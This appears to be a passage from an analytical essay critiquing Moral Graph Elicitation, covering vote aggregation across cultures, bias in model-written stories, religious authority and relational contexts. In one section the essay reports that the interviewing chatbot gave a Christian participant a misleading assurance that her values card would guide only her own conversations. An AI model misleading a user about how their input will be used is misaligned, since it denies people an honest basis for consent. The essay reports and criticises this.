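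So the order was most secure in describing how children grow out of fear of punishment and simple bargaining, and least secure in ranking the considered views of adults. The moral graph is in the less secure position because its voters compare cards by adults who have thought about what they care about, and few of its arrows concern anything as basic as learning that other people have feelings.

An important advantage of MGE is that it lets participants decide which values are wiser, whereas Kohlberg decided what counted as higher and trained scorers to apply his criteria. People from a kibbutz could submit a card about communal equality and vote for it. This only helps if enough of them take part and the rule for counting votes does not cancel out their answers.

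### Counting two populations together

Suppose 500 people from two populations vote on the move from discipline to curiosity, and a majority is enough to add an arrow to the graph. In this example, which uses invented numbers, population A supplies 350 voters, of whom 80% approve, and population B supplies 150, of whom 30% approve. That makes 280 plus 45, or 325 approvals, which is 65% of all votes. The arrow goes into the graph even though most voters in B don't accept it.

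More generally, if $w$ is A's share of the voters and $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two rates of approval, the pooled approval is

$$p = w\,p_A + (1-w)\,p_B$$

With approval at 80% and 30%, $p$ exceeds one half when A supplies more than 40% of the voters. If the researchers had recruited 100 people from A and 400 from B, approval would have been 40% and the arrow would have failed. So whoever sets the recruitment targets helps decide what is wise. With the original numbers, the arrow would pass even if nobody in B approved it, because A's 280 votes are 56% of the total.

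The 105 people in B who didn't approve don't necessarily think discipline is wiser than curiosity. Some may think the narrator became neither more nor less wise, and others may be unsure or may not believe the story. A graph for B alone would therefore have no arrow between the two cards, rather than a reversed one. In 2023, the Meaning Alignment Institute described a stricter rule that also counted answers of "less wise" and "unrelated". That rule might have removed the pooled arrow, depending on how the dissenters divided among those answers.

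There are at least four ways to combine the votes:

| Rule | Result in the example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pool all the votes | The arrow applies to everyone | The larger sample overrules the smaller one, and nobody can tell from the graph |
| Make a separate graph for each population | A has the arrow and B doesn't | Each graph needs its own large sample, and populations can't learn from one another |
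| Make one graph and label each arrow with the populations that approve it | The arrow carries the label "A" | Developers still have to decide which label applies to a particular user |
| Require a majority in every population | There is no arrow | Any one population can block an arrow, so few arrows may be left |

The inventors object to voting on values because a simple count ignores people's circumstances. The same objection applies to pooling two societies and taking a majority vote on the arrows, which mark one value as wiser than another.

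Requiring a majority in every population would be the safest basis for claiming that people around the world regard a value as wiser, but the requirement would be hard to meet. If each population independently had a 90% chance of approving a given arrow (again an invented figure), 81% of arrows would pass with two populations and only 35% with ten. This rule also resembles what Klingefjord and colleagues call bridging, which means looking for whatever the most diverse people agree on. They reject bridging because it would cut off moral learning that has begun in one place and not yet reached the rest.

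Separate graphs avoid both problems, but they prevent people from being persuaded by values from elsewhere. A mother in A might find B's card about patient, affectionate training wiser than anything her neighbours had written, if she saw it. Separate graphs also need more participants. In the American trial, 500 people judged three stories each, giving at most 1,500 votes, or an average of no more than 15 for each of the 100 arrows in the final graph. If voters were evenly divided over an arrow, at least ten of 15 votes would still favour it about 15% of the time. Splitting the same 500 people among five countries would leave about three votes per arrow in each.

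Labelled arrows seem the best way to store the results. If researchers record which population each vote came from, they can work out any of the other three graphs later, but they can't recover B's objection from a pooled total. However, the labels don't determine what a model should do. A father in Ohio whose parents came from Taipei might belong to A, B or neither on homework, and a model that guessed from his surname would be stereotyping him. It also isn't obvious what counts as a population. Indians disagree a great deal about values, so the label "India" could hide the disagreements that the labels are supposed to show.

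It would be better to find out why the populations disagree. If people in B reject the arrow because one examination at 18 decides what work a child can get, researchers could add the examination to the context. Parents in A who face a similar examination might then vote with B. Klingefjord and colleagues treat this kind of disagreement as a misunderstanding about contexts rather than a conflict of values. For conflicts that remain, where the arrows form a cycle, they suggest personalised models or some other method, such as voting. Two populations that drew opposite arrows would produce the smallest possible cycle.

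### How the stories may tilt the vote

All these rules count votes on stories, so a slanted story would affect them all. A slant is likely because GPT-4 is instructed to say what the person gained from the change, but not what they lost.

The opposite story is easy to write. A young woman follows her curiosity from the violin to pottery to Portuguese and never gets very good at any of them. Then a strict teacher makes her practise scales every morning for a year. She can finally play the music she loves, and she realises that her curiosity had needed discipline all along. Many of the Americans who thought the astronomer had become wiser would probably think the same of her.

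Researchers could check this by showing half of the voters one story and the other half its reverse. If 70% approved of each story, the votes would show that people like stories about personal growth, and the arrow would mean very little. The same check would help explain why so few Americans in the original trial disagreed about the direction of arrows. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model could bias the stories, and say more work is needed on how far a convincing story can sway people.

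When several cultures are involved, the model may also know some of them better than others. In *EvalMORAAL*, Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025) asked 20 language models how acceptable various acts are in particular countries and compared the answers with two international surveys. The models' estimates correlated with the survey answers at an average of 0.82 in Western regions and 0.61 elsewhere. GPT-4 did fairly well on the World Values Survey, at 0.85 overall. Such a figure can overstate how well a model knows particular cultures, because the correlation runs across topics as well as countries, and a model can achieve much of it by knowing which acts people nearly everywhere condemn.

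*Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' estimates of the moral norms of 48 nations with answers from 90,802 people. The models were more accurate about Western societies and tended to stereotype others, especially in the Middle East. An earlier version of the research, *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, identifies them as OpenAI's GPT models. They overestimated how much people care about preventing harm and underestimated how much they care about purity. A story about an Emirati family would therefore be set in the region where such models were least reliable.

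These two studies asked models to describe other people's morals. *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) instead asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for its own judgement on whether acts such as divorce or tax evasion can be justified. The questions came from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. The study asked each question ten times in every language the surveys had used, and combined the answers into a score for each country.

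The language affected the model's answers but didn't reproduce the differences between countries. In the model's answers, Western, rich and democratic countries were closer to the rest of the world than they are in the surveys. Distances within each of the two groups stayed about the same or grew slightly. On abortion, divorce and similar questions, the model's answers clustered around the range typical of Western countries. On political violence, they varied more than people's answers do. Translating the story prompt into Arabic or Hausa would therefore not be enough to make GPT-4o-mini write from an Emirati or a Nigerian point of view.

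The study closest to MGE's procedure is about the morals of stories. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) translated summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country, into 14 languages. For every story in every language, three people wrote what they thought its lesson was, which produced 588 human-written morals. Wu and Piper also collected morals for the same stories from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and five smaller open models from the Gemma, Phi, Aya and Qwen families.

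Most of the models' lessons varied less across languages than people's did. For one story, GPT-4o's moral contained the word "justice" in 12 of the 14 languages, and Gemini's did in seven. Two of the smaller models varied more than people, but Wu and Piper attributed this to poor answers rather than cultural sensitivity. GPT-4o and Gemini also leaned towards common themes such as security and kindness, and mentioned power, achievement and pleasure less often than people did.

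Human readers nevertheless preferred morals written by GPT-4o to those written by people. In a survey with more than 2,100 comparisons, readers in all 14 language groups chose between morals without knowing who had written them. Among the human-written morals, they slightly favoured those by people from their own culture over those by foreigners.

This suggests that MGE's stories could go wrong in two ways at once. The model may describe a growth in wisdom in terms that suit the widest audience, and readers may then approve of the story because it is agreeable and well written. Approval in several countries would look like evidence of shared wisdom even if the model had removed whatever people there would have argued about.

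However, two people who read a story in the same language gave only slightly more similar morals than two who read it in different languages, and the gap was at the edge of statistical significance. If people across cultures draw similar lessons from stories, a model that narrows the range further may do little damage. But Wu and Piper recruited these readers through Prolific, whose users may resemble one another more than the populations of their countries do. The countries also didn't include Nigeria.

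These studies all used older models, and newer ones may do better. That wouldn't fix the existing American graph, which depends on GPT-4. Nobody has yet tested whether stories written by a language model sway voters in one culture more than voters in another, which is the effect that matters most here.

Klingefjord and colleagues suggest that real accounts from participants' own interviews could one day replace the generated stories. This would greatly improve a trial in several countries, because a mother from Taipei could describe how she came to combine strictness with affection, and the model wouldn't have to imagine it. But Wu and Piper's result suggests that if her plain account competed with GPT-4's polished stories about American values, voters might prefer those stories for their writing. Within any one graph, either people should write all of the stories or a model should edit all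 of them to the same standard. If a model edits them, the mother should see the edited version of her account before anyone votes on it.

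## Religious commitment, authority and truth

One participant in the American trial read the card that would represent her, asked for a change and didn't get it. Her interview is the one that Klingefjord and colleagues publish in full. In it, the chatbot misclassified her fear and worry as things she attends to when making decisions. She began by telling the pregnant girl to do what Jesus would want. She wrote that life is sacred to God, that the baby feels pain and has a soul, and that an abortion would be murder.

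A language model gave her opening answer about abortion the highest ideology score of any. The scoring prompt used a looser test than the paper's own definition of an ideological statement. It counted slogans, attempts to persuade, and "strong normative judgments about the lives of others" as ideological. By that test, "Don't drink and drive" is ideological, and so is any commandment that applies to more than one person.

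### From a commandment to a card

The chatbot told her that she seemed to value life as sacred, and asked for a personal story. She argued instead that God forbids killing and never exempted babies from that law, although people in ancient times already had ways to abort them. The chatbot took this to mean that faith influenced her values, and asked about a difficult decision that her faith had guided.

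She answered by describing a time when it hadn't. In college she had thought she was pregnant, and although she was a Christian, she would have had an abortion because she was more concerned about herself. Since then she had matured in her faith and stopped being pro-choice. The chatbot concluded that she valued maturing and reflecting, which can change a person's perspective. But she was describing a mistake she had corrected, which suggests that she valued the convictions she had reached rather than the change in perspective.

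She then said that she thinks of how others would feel and doesn't just focus on herself. Later she said that the Bible tells Christians what to do in almost any circumstance. The chatbot asked whether consulting the Bible made her more confident and more aligned with her values. She said yes, and the chatbot produced "Religious Adherence", a card that instructs ChatGPT to help users adhere to their religious beliefs. The card lists feelings of loyalty and blessing, actions that fit the beliefs, the consequences of not adhering to them, and situations where they guide decisions. She had mentioned neither loyalty nor blessing. Her remark about how others would feel, the clearest attentional policy in the conversation, isn't on the card.

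She approved the card on condition that the user was a Christian. She believed that Jesus is the only way to God, so encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to keep their faith would violate her own. The chatbot told her that the card was specific to her and wouldn't guide ChatGPT's conversations with everyone. She refused again, and the chatbot asked her to think only of her own conversations with ChatGPT. She said yes, "but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked her for submitting her value without ever offering her a revised card.

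The chatbot's assurance was misleading because there was no separate ChatGPT for her card to guide. Cards go into a shared graph, which the Meaning Alignment Institute wanted to use to train one model for people of all cultures.

| Her view | The card | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| God forbids killing, and unborn babies are no exception | Actions that fit the user's religious beliefs | The command |
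| Christianity is true and other religions are false | "The user's religious beliefs" | The claim to truth |
| Abortion is murder, whatever the girl believes | Help for users in following what they believe | The command's authority over people who don't accept it |
| ChatGPT should give this help only to Christians | Help for users of any religion | The limit on who gets help |

The card therefore applies the command only to people who already believe in it, though the command presumably binds everyone. It also extends to everyone the help that the participant wanted to reserve for Christians. Suppose the girl belongs to a church that accepts abortion in some circumstances, as several American churches do. A model that followed the card would help her act on her church's teaching, and the participant would think the model had helped a Christian commit murder.

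According to the Meaning Alignment Institute's 2023 report, religious rules often exist to protect underlying values. But according to a footnote, some rules have no underlying value, and in those cases the chatbot "tends to find something else that really matters to the user". This may have happened here.

Theologians have long disagreed about whether divine commands are based on some further good. Thomas Aquinas thought that God's law directs people to their own good, so he could have answered the chatbot's question about what good a rule makes possible. The Ash'ari school of Islamic theology held that acts are good because God commands them. Yet al-Ghazali, one of its most famous members, also listed goods the law protects, including life and property. A believer can therefore name the good a command serves and still deny that this good is why she must obey.

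### When conscience wins

"Religious Adherence" falls in a part of the moral graph about religion. The winning card in that part was "Faith-anchored personal growth", under which ChatGPT should consider a person's own relationship with their faith and the importance of their conscience.

This would make some people wiser. A man who keeps the rules because his congregation would talk if he didn't could learn to ask what his faith requires of him, and most religious teachers would welcome that. The "Religious Adherence" card also has so little content that almost any card with more would improve on it.

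MGE's definition of "wiser" sets a harder test by requiring that someone who has learned to choose by the new value no longer need the old one in that context. The participant would still need the old value if the girl's conscience were clear about having an abortion but the Bible, as the participant reads it, forbade it. Whether conscience should prevail in such a case depends on what conscience is, and religious traditions have their own teachings about that.

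- **Catholic.** The Catechism teaches that people must always obey the certain judgement of their conscience. It adds that this judgement can be wrong and that the Church's teaching should guide its formation. Among the sources of error it lists rejection of the Church's authority and a mistaken idea of the autonomy of conscience.
- **Protestant.** Luther told the Diet of Worms in 1521 that his conscience was captive to the word of God. The Westminster Confession of the 1640s calls God alone the lord of conscience and frees it from human doctrines that are contrary to scripture. Conscience is thus free from bishops but bound by the Bible, which is close to the participant's own view. Many liberal Protestants give it more freedom.
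- **Islamic.** The Qur'an says that believers have no choice in a matter once God and his messenger have decided it. In a well-known hadith, a report of Muhammad's words, he tells a man to consult his heart whatever rulings others give him. The medieval scholar Ibn Rajab applied this advice to doubtful matters, not to those that revelation settles.
- **Hindu.** The law code of Manu gives the sources of right conduct as the Vedas, the tradition of those who know them, the behaviour of good people, and what satisfies oneself. Commentators narrowed the last of these, for example to the satisfaction of the learned. Other Hindus gave personal devotion more weight. According to tradition, the poet Mirabai defied her royal in-laws out of love for Krishna.

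All of these sources leave room for individual judgement, but they also recognise something outside the individual that can correct it. Klingefjord and colleagues mention no such thing when they describe the winning card. The result is wiser than unthinking conformity, but it is theologically partial because it favours believers who treat conscience as the final authority.

In the preface to the 2012 edition of *Politics of Piety*, a study of devout women in Cairo, Mahmood (2012) explains why this partiality is easy to miss. The idea of religion as a private matter of individual belief has a Protestant history, and it has become the standard by which people judge other traditions. American voters could mistake it for a description of all religion.

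The researchers didn't match their sample to the American population by religion. Muslims and Hindus each make up about 1% of American adults, so a typical sample of 500 would include about five of each. Each participant judged three stories, so five Muslims could have cast at most 15 votes in the trial.

Klingefjord and colleagues reply that 89% of people with a "less wise" value endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. This figure doesn't support their inference that most participants who began with an ideological answer were impressed by the winner too. It covers everyone with a "less wise" value, including people who had talked about a boy's homework. If there were 400 of them, 44 didn't endorse the winner, and those 44 could include every participant who had started from a command of God. The paper does compare more and less ideological participants, but on whether their own values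 expressed what they cared about.

The question behind the 89% figure was also only about fairness. A devout woman could think the vote was fair but the result was wrong, as people often do after elections.

### Learning to be shy

The anthropologist Saba Mahmood challenged the contrast between submitting to religious authority and thinking for oneself. She did two years of fieldwork, from 1995 to 1997, among women who met in Cairo's mosques to teach one another scripture and pious conduct. *Feminist Theory, Agency, and the Liberatory Subject* (Mahmood, 2006), an excerpt from *Politics of Piety* (2005), describes four working women in their thirties who had become experts in piety. None came from a devout family, and some had fought their relatives to become devout, so they weren't simply meeting other people's expectations, which Edelman's checklist would exclude.

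One of them, Amal, was outspoken and confident. She used to think that acting shy would be hypocritical, because she didn't feel shy. Then she read a passage in the Qur'an about a woman who approaches Moses shyly, and realised that shyness was a good deed and that she would have to create the feeling in herself by acting shy. Her friend Nama compared this to wearing the veil. A woman is embarrassed at first, and people tell her she looks old and will never find a husband. She wears it because God commands it, and in time she feels uncomfortable without it.

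Mahmood traces this way of learning to Aristotle, who thought people become brave by doing brave things, as they become builders by building. Al-Ghazali adapted the idea for Muslims, and popular booklets on piety in Egypt still draw on his exercises. Mahmood concludes that people exercise agency in how they live out norms as well as in resisting them.

MGE's definition of a value can accommodate Amal, who thought that attending to shyness before she felt any was part of living well. Nama's view would be harder to capture in the interview. If the chatbot asked what good thing the rule about veiling makes possible, she might well say modesty, and the card would then be about modesty and leave out the veil. Asking this routine question would therefore settle an Egyptian dispute in favour of secularist writers such as Muhammad Said al-Ashmawi, who argued that modesty is a trait of character and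 doesn't require any particular clothing. Most of the mosque women held that the veil both produces modesty and is part of it, so a woman can't take it off once she has learned to be modest.

The vote could also go against Amal. "Embodied Authenticity", one of the cards Klingefjord and colleagues use to illustrate kinds of honesty, is about speaking and acting in line with one's inner truth. GPT-4 could easily write a story in which a woman stops performing a shyness she doesn't feel and starts to live by that card, and many Americans would probably call her wiser. Amal did the opposite, starting with something like the card's view of sincerity and coming to think it was a mistake.

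But Amal isn't a typical Muslim. In *Being good in Ramadan* (2009), the anthropologist Samuli Schielke argues that researchers' heavy focus on consistently pious Muslims has obscured the great majority, who are pious at some times and undisciplined at others. Schielke studied young people in a village in northern Egypt, where Ramadan is a time of exceptional piety. Mahmood also writes that many Muslims strongly disagree with the mosque movement's idea of religion. A trial in Egypt would need interviews with people who pray only in Ramadan as well as people like Amal.

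Other critics think Mahmood concedes too much to submission. *Mahmood, Liberalism, and Agency* (2016) argues that her picture of liberalism is a caricature, because liberals are committed to protecting basic rights as well as to procedures. On this view, nobody can defend a practice that overrides a person's standing in the community by saying that some form of flourishing requires it. Mahmood had already answered similar complaints by explaining that she wanted to understand the women's practices, not to recommend them. That is a fair answer from an anthropologist, but developers can't give it, because they recommend a card when they train a model on it.

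It can be hard to tell whether a woman's submission is her own. *Islamist Women's Agency and Relational Autonomy* examines why two philosophers, Marina Oshana and Andrea Westlund, disagree about an imagined "Taliban woman", although both think that autonomy depends on relationships. Oshana denies that the woman is autonomous, because other people control how she lives. Westlund thinks she can be, if she is ready to answer for her commitments when someone questions them. A chatbot could find out whether a woman answers for her commitments, but a short conversation is a poor way to learn what would happen to her if she gave them up.

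### Purity

Amal and Nama lived in one city in the 1990s, but a psychological study gives a wider view of one part of religious morality. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic), Mohammad Atari and colleagues (2023) developed a questionnaire on six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. One of their studies surveyed 3,902 people in 19 countries, including Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, two of the three countries where Klingefjord and colleagues were unsure about MGE.

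The purity items cover chastity, treating the body as a temple, and similar matters. Agreement with them varied considerably and was generally lower in western Europe than in the African and Muslim-majority countries. The concern most closely connected with the others also differed from place to place. Someone who cares about purity may think an act defiles a person even if it harms nobody and the person learns from it. Voters who don't share that concern would have little reason to see a card about purity as wiser than one about personal growth.

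This is evidence that a moral graph from Lagos or Abu Dhabi could differ from the American one, but it doesn't show how many people there obey God in the way Nama does, because purity and religious obedience are different things. An atheist in California might endorse the purity item about preferring natural medicines, and a Christian with no interest in purity may still think that God forbids killing.

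### What a shared model has to leave out

MGE's inventors have a good reason not to put the participant's whole view into a model. ChatGPT serves people of many faiths. This participant believes that Jesus is the only way to God, a Muslim participant might believe that Muhammad was the last prophet, and no model can act on both beliefs. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls similarly argued that the state's basic principles should rest on ideas that reasonable citizens of different faiths can accept. He did not say that the religious doctrines this leaves out are false, or that people shouldn't live by them.

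But this doesn't justify leaving her claim out of the record of what she values, only out of the model's instructions. Klingefjord and colleagues describe her card as a "substantial reduction in ideology", which implies that the interview removed only rhetoric. Their definition partly supports them, because "Jesus is the only way to the Father" is a belief rather than a criterion for choosing. But the belief affects what she attends to. Because she thinks the Bible is true, she looks for what it commands even when the answer is unwelcome. Someone who loves it as part of the family's heritage might look for comforting passages instead, yet both people could end up with a "Religious Adherence" card.

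If the reason is political, the chatbot can say so. It could have told her that ChatGPT also serves Muslims and Buddhists and would help them with their faiths, then asked whether she still wanted to submit the card. She might have withdrawn it. Klingefjord and colleagues want people to recognise and endorse the values that shape a model, so her refusal would have been worth recording. The winning card in her part of the graph calls for ChatGPT to take personal conscience seriously, and she had objected on grounds of conscience to the card she was submitting.

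The political reason also doesn't apply to everything left out of her card. People of other faiths and some atheists also accept the prohibition on abortion, so it isn't exclusive to one religion. Developers could leave it out because people disagree about abortion, but then they would have to leave out the opposing view too. "Informed Autonomy", the top-ranked card in the abortion scenario, seems to imply that the girl may choose abortion once she is well informed, which the participant denies.

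A model can explain a religious claim without adopting it. It could tell a Catholic girl that her church teaches that abortion is gravely wrong whether or not she agrees. That would preserve the command, its claim to truth and its scope, and a Hindu or an atheist could agree that it describes Catholic teaching accurately. Gong (2026), a leader of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, has called for evaluations of how AI systems portray people of faith and their beliefs. This kind of accuracy is easier to check than wisdom, but it doesn't determine what else the model should tell the girl.

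Another question is who should state a religion's teaching. In *The Coming Flood*, Kadous (2026) reflects on a two-day meeting between religious leaders and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and expects changes in how the company and faith traditions shape Claude's moral formation. Leaders can state their tradition's doctrine with an authority that 500 people recruited online don't have, so a developer who used only MGE could miss the teaching. But leaders can't always speak for how believers live or think. In surveys, most American Catholics say that abortion should be legal in most cases, a position their bishops reject, and a developer who asked only the bishops would miss this disagreement.

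Believers may be especially likely to ask a chatbot for moral advice. Zheng (2026), in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, found that more religious people were more open to doing so, mainly because they tend to seek moral guidance from many sources. A smaller reason was that they saw AI as having more authority as a moral adviser. A girl who sees ChatGPT as a moral authority might think its advice to follow her conscience is neutral, even though her pastor would tell her to read the Bible first.

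## Relationships and roles in the definition of a context

A pastor who knew the girl would also know her age and whether her parents would support her. A moral graph can include few such facts, because the context on each arrow is only a short phrase that a language model wrote, such as "When advising someone in distress".

In a demonstration by Klingefjord and colleagues, a language model also uses the context phrases while talking to users. It writes new phrases from the conversation so far, matches them to the phrases on the arrows, and retrieves the cards that won in those contexts. It repeats this as the conversation goes on, because a different value may apply if, for example, someone who began by asking for advice starts to panic.

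### What the phrase leaves out

The user in the demonstration is the parent of a boy who doesn't want to take his Ritalin. He hates how it makes him feel, and he is bored at school. The parent is overwhelmed, and the teachers get angry when the boy doesn't take the drug. The context "When advising someone in distress" would fit this well, but it would fit just as well if the user were one of the teachers, or the boy's 17-year-old sister, who has no right to decide about his medicine. It leaves out the boy, what the parent owes him, and who will find out what the parent decides.

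These omissions are odd, because the inventors' own examples of circumstances that shape values, such as having a family of 12, are facts about the people around someone. Since MGE, unlike Schwartz's theory, ties values to situations, it depends heavily on how it describes those situations.

The definition allows a short phrase to be specific, as in "When a child's teachers want him medicated", but doesn't require it, so the language model determines which details are treated as morally relevant. If people in different cultures would pick out different details, the model's selection favours some of those people before anyone has voted.

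### The same act between different people

People blame a mother who could feed her hungry child but doesn't far more than a restaurant owner who turns away someone who can't pay. Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) use this example in *How social relationships shape moral wrongness judgments*, which tests what features of a relationship explain the difference. They asked 423 Americans how much each of 20 common relationships should involve care, reciprocity, hierarchy and mating. Housemates averaged 87 for reciprocity and 25 for care, while a boss and an employee averaged 85 for hierarchy and 8 for care. Another 1,320 Americans each considered one relationship and judged how wrong 12 everyday acts would be within it, such as refusing a reasonable order or walking away from someone who is crying.

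A statistical model based on the first group's expectations explained 69% of the variation in how wrong the second group judged the acts to be. Models based on closeness, interdependence or genetic relatedness each explained 44%, and even that was probably due to other variables, since none of the three was significantly linked to the judgments. (An *Author Correction* (2024) changed several figures but none of the conclusions.) So in describing a moral context, what two people expect of each other is more informative than whether they are related or close.

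These expectations seem to vary between countries. Earp and colleagues studied only Americans, but they cite earlier work in which residents of Mysore, in southern India, expected care from a wider range of people than residents of New Haven did. In another study they cite, American wives felt that a husband should care more for his wife than for his mother, and Egyptian wives felt the opposite.

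The anthropologist Alan Fiske offers a way to describe such differences without a separate vocabulary for each country. He proposed that people everywhere build their relationships from four models:

- **Communal sharing.** The members belong together and don't keep accounts.
- **Authority ranking.** Those below defer, and those above lead and protect.
- **Equality matching.** People take turns and return favours in kind.
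- **Market pricing.** People get benefits in proportion to what they put in.

In Fiske's theory, cultures supply the rules about which model applies to whom. An uncle who employs his niece might treat her as family, as a subordinate or as hired labour, and an act that is fair under one model can be an insult under another. *Do Social Relationships Influence Moral Judgment?* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of doing 80% of a job and receiving half the pay. This is unfair when the job was shared with a stranger, but someone who had worked with their parents might not keep track of who did how much.

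Ding and colleagues asked 301 Chinese and 273 American participants to imagine that a parent, a superior, a colleague or a salesperson had wronged them. The Chinese participants judged superiors, colleagues and salespeople more harshly than the Americans did, but judged parents more leniently. With a context phrase that left out the relationship, researchers could find at most one average difference between the countries, and could not see that it reverses for parents. However, the American participants were about 16 years older on average, and people's views of their parents may change between the ages of 28 and 44.

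Rank can matter separately from closeness. In experiments reported in *Deference in Indians' decision making*, participants chose clothes or courses after thinking about what someone else expected of them. Indians were more likely than Americans to follow an authority figure's expectations, but not more likely to follow their peers' expectations.

In Miller and Bersoff's dilemma about a stolen train ticket, Indians were more likely than Americans to put a friend first. If a language model had summarised that dilemma as "When considering a minor theft", the summary would have left out the friend, and the Indians' answer would look like a tolerance of stealing.

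Not every Asian society puts loyalty first. In four experiments with 2,688 people, Japanese participants were less likely than Americans to protect someone close to them who had done wrong, because they were more concerned about the effect on society. The difference disappeared when the participants themselves were the victims. The definition of a context therefore also needs to include who else could be harmed.

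### Duties that depend on who one is

Hindu ethics has long described duties like these as part of *dharma*, which covers duty, law and right conduct. Some duties apply to everyone, such as telling the truth and not causing injury. Others are *viśeṣa-dharma*, or context-specific duties, which traditionally depend on things like a person's class and stage of life. In the Bhagavad Gita, the warrior Arjuna doesn't want to fight a war against his own relatives and teachers, but Krishna tells him that fighting is a warrior's duty. Context-specific duty can therefore require someone to act against their own family.

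The poet and scholar A. K. Ramanujan argued in "Is There an Indian Way of Thinking?" (1989) that Indian tradition favours context-sensitive rules, while the modern West prefers context-free ones. Psychologists have mostly shared the Western preference. In a 2011 review, Sachdeva, Singh and Medin found that research on culture and moral decisions had largely been a search for universal principles.

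Ramanujan's examples also show the danger of the first preference. Under the law code of Manu, a warrior who insults a Brahmin pays a fine, a merchant pays a larger one, and a member of the servant class receives corporal punishment. B. R. Ambedkar, who was born into an "untouchable" caste and later led the drafting of India's constitution, publicly burned the code in 1927. Including people's roles in a context can make the description of their duties more accurate, but it can also preserve a ranking that those at the bottom reject.

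### What models advise about a friend's crime

In 2024 the AI researcher Kush Varshney argued that alignment should take account of *viśeṣa-dharma* (context-specific notions of right and wrong) as well as universal principles. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) draws on this argument to interpret an experiment with six language models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each prompt, someone witnesses a stranger, acquaintance, friend or family member commit an assault, a burglary or a fraud, at one of four levels of seriousness. Each model answered whether it is right to report the offender, whether people do report in that situation, and whether the model itself would.

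All three kinds of answer favoured reporting more for serious crimes and less for people close to the witness, but by very different amounts. On average, the models answered more than 90% of the time that reporting was right and that they would do it, but they predicted that people would report only about half of the time. Asked about a best friend who burgles a house, OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting was right because personal relationships shouldn't outweigh the responsibility to act. It then predicted that people wouldn't report, partly out of loyalty. The study concludes that consistently giving loyalty so little weight may be "internally coherent yet culturally selective".

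The gap isn't a fault in itself. Someone who expects most people to keep a lost wallet can still be right to advise returning it. To show that the models undervalue loyalty, researchers would need to know what people think they ought to do, and the study has little evidence about this. Four annotators judged whether the offender should be reported in 80 of the cases, and their answers were fairly close to the models' predictions of what people do. The models' own standard may therefore have been stricter than the annotators', but four people can't represent even one culture. The prompts were all in English and didn't specify a country when asking the models to predict what people would do.

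The experiment also treats a parent, a sibling and a child as equally close. Earp and colleagues' evidence suggests that closeness poorly predicts how people judge an act, and a tradition in which duties depend on context would distinguish a son's duties to his father from a father's duties to his son.

MGE could correct a tendency to ignore such duties, because its arrows record what people consider wise, regardless of what the model would have advised. But a language model writes the contexts. If it treats a relationship as a temptation to resist when deciding what is right, it might also leave the relationship out of the context, and people would then never vote on whether it matters.

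### An uncle's expenses

Suppose that a user called Meera writes, "My uncle has been altering invoices to pad his travel expenses. Should I report him?" The present method might describe the context as "When deciding whether to report wrongdoing". A fuller record, drawn from what she says over the next few messages, could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Relationship | Niece and uncle; he is the elder and paid for her schooling after her father died |
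| Role | He is a sales manager; she is a teacher and has no connection with his company |
| Obligation | She feels she owes him gratitude and a chance to put things right; he owes his employer 2,000 dollars and an honest account |
| Setting | He told her in confidence; nobody else is under suspicion; her grandmother lives on his salary; the family would know who had reported him |

Two values cards compete. "Impartial Accountability" directs attention to evidence that would stand up to scrutiny, safe ways to report, people who would lose out if the fraud continued, and whether the user would report a stranger for the same thing. "Helping Him Put It Right" directs attention to chances to tell him plainly that the fraud has to stop, the relative whose advice he would accept, signs that he is really paying the money back, and the point at which keeping quiet would leave someone else to bear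 the loss.

Voters who saw only the phrase would probably picture a colleague and might well choose the first card. They could imagine someone who used to settle such things privately, got only excuses, and learned to use the proper channels.

The record provides good support for the second card. The card keeps what mattered in the first by requiring that the fraud stop and the employer get the money back, and it balances this with what Meera owes her uncle. It also includes what to watch for in case the private approach fails. If she can choose by it without needing the first card, it meets MGE's definition of the wiser value in this context.

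Suppose one field changes, and Meera is now the company's accountant, whose job is to approve the expense claims. She owes her employer honest accounts, and each claim she approves makes her part of the fraud. "Impartial Accountability" is then the better card for her, although a third card that also had her look for a chance to tell her uncle before she reports him might be better than either. As with Arjuna, the duties of her role can outweigh her duties to her family.

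It is unclear whether real voters would agree. The Japanese results suggest that some would want the teacher to report him too. At least they would be disagreeing about the same case, whereas with the short phrase each voter has to imagine the uncle.

The record should also include who is giving the advice. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the best values for a language model may sometimes differ from those for a person. An aunt giving the advice could call the uncle that evening, and she would have to live with the result. Neither is true of a model. If Meera is using a company laptop, her employer may also be able to read her conversation with the model.

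### What finer contexts cost

Every field that separates contexts also separates votes. If participants make $J$ judgments about $E$ arrows, and the added fields have $k_1$, $k_2$ and so on possible entries, then the average number of judgments for each arrow in each context is

$$n = \frac{J}{E \times k_1 \times k_2 \times \cdots}$$

Starting from the American trial's maximum of 1,500 judgments, or 15 per arrow, this is what would happen if researchers added fields with a few fixed entries and every combination occurred equally often:

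| Fields added | Contexts in place of one | Judgments per arrow | Participants needed to keep 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 15 | 500 |
| Rank (above, equal, below) | 3 | 5 | 1,500 |
| Rank and Fiske's four models | 12 | 1.25 | 6,000 |
| Rank, Fiske's models and whether an outsider is harmed | 24 | 0.6 | 12,000 |

At the median of 15 minutes each, 12,000 participants would spend 3,000 hours in total. Keeping the votes of five countries separate would raise the total to 15,000 hours. The actual time would be somewhat lower, because some combinations hardly ever occur.

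At the far end of this scale, the context is everything the user wrote. Klingefjord and colleagues say that the context in their experiments "is simply the prompt", although they define it elsewhere as a short phrase. Using the whole prompt loses no information and worked for a trial with three scenarios. But with millions of users, hardly any two prompts would match, so hardly any arrow would have votes from a case exactly like the user's.

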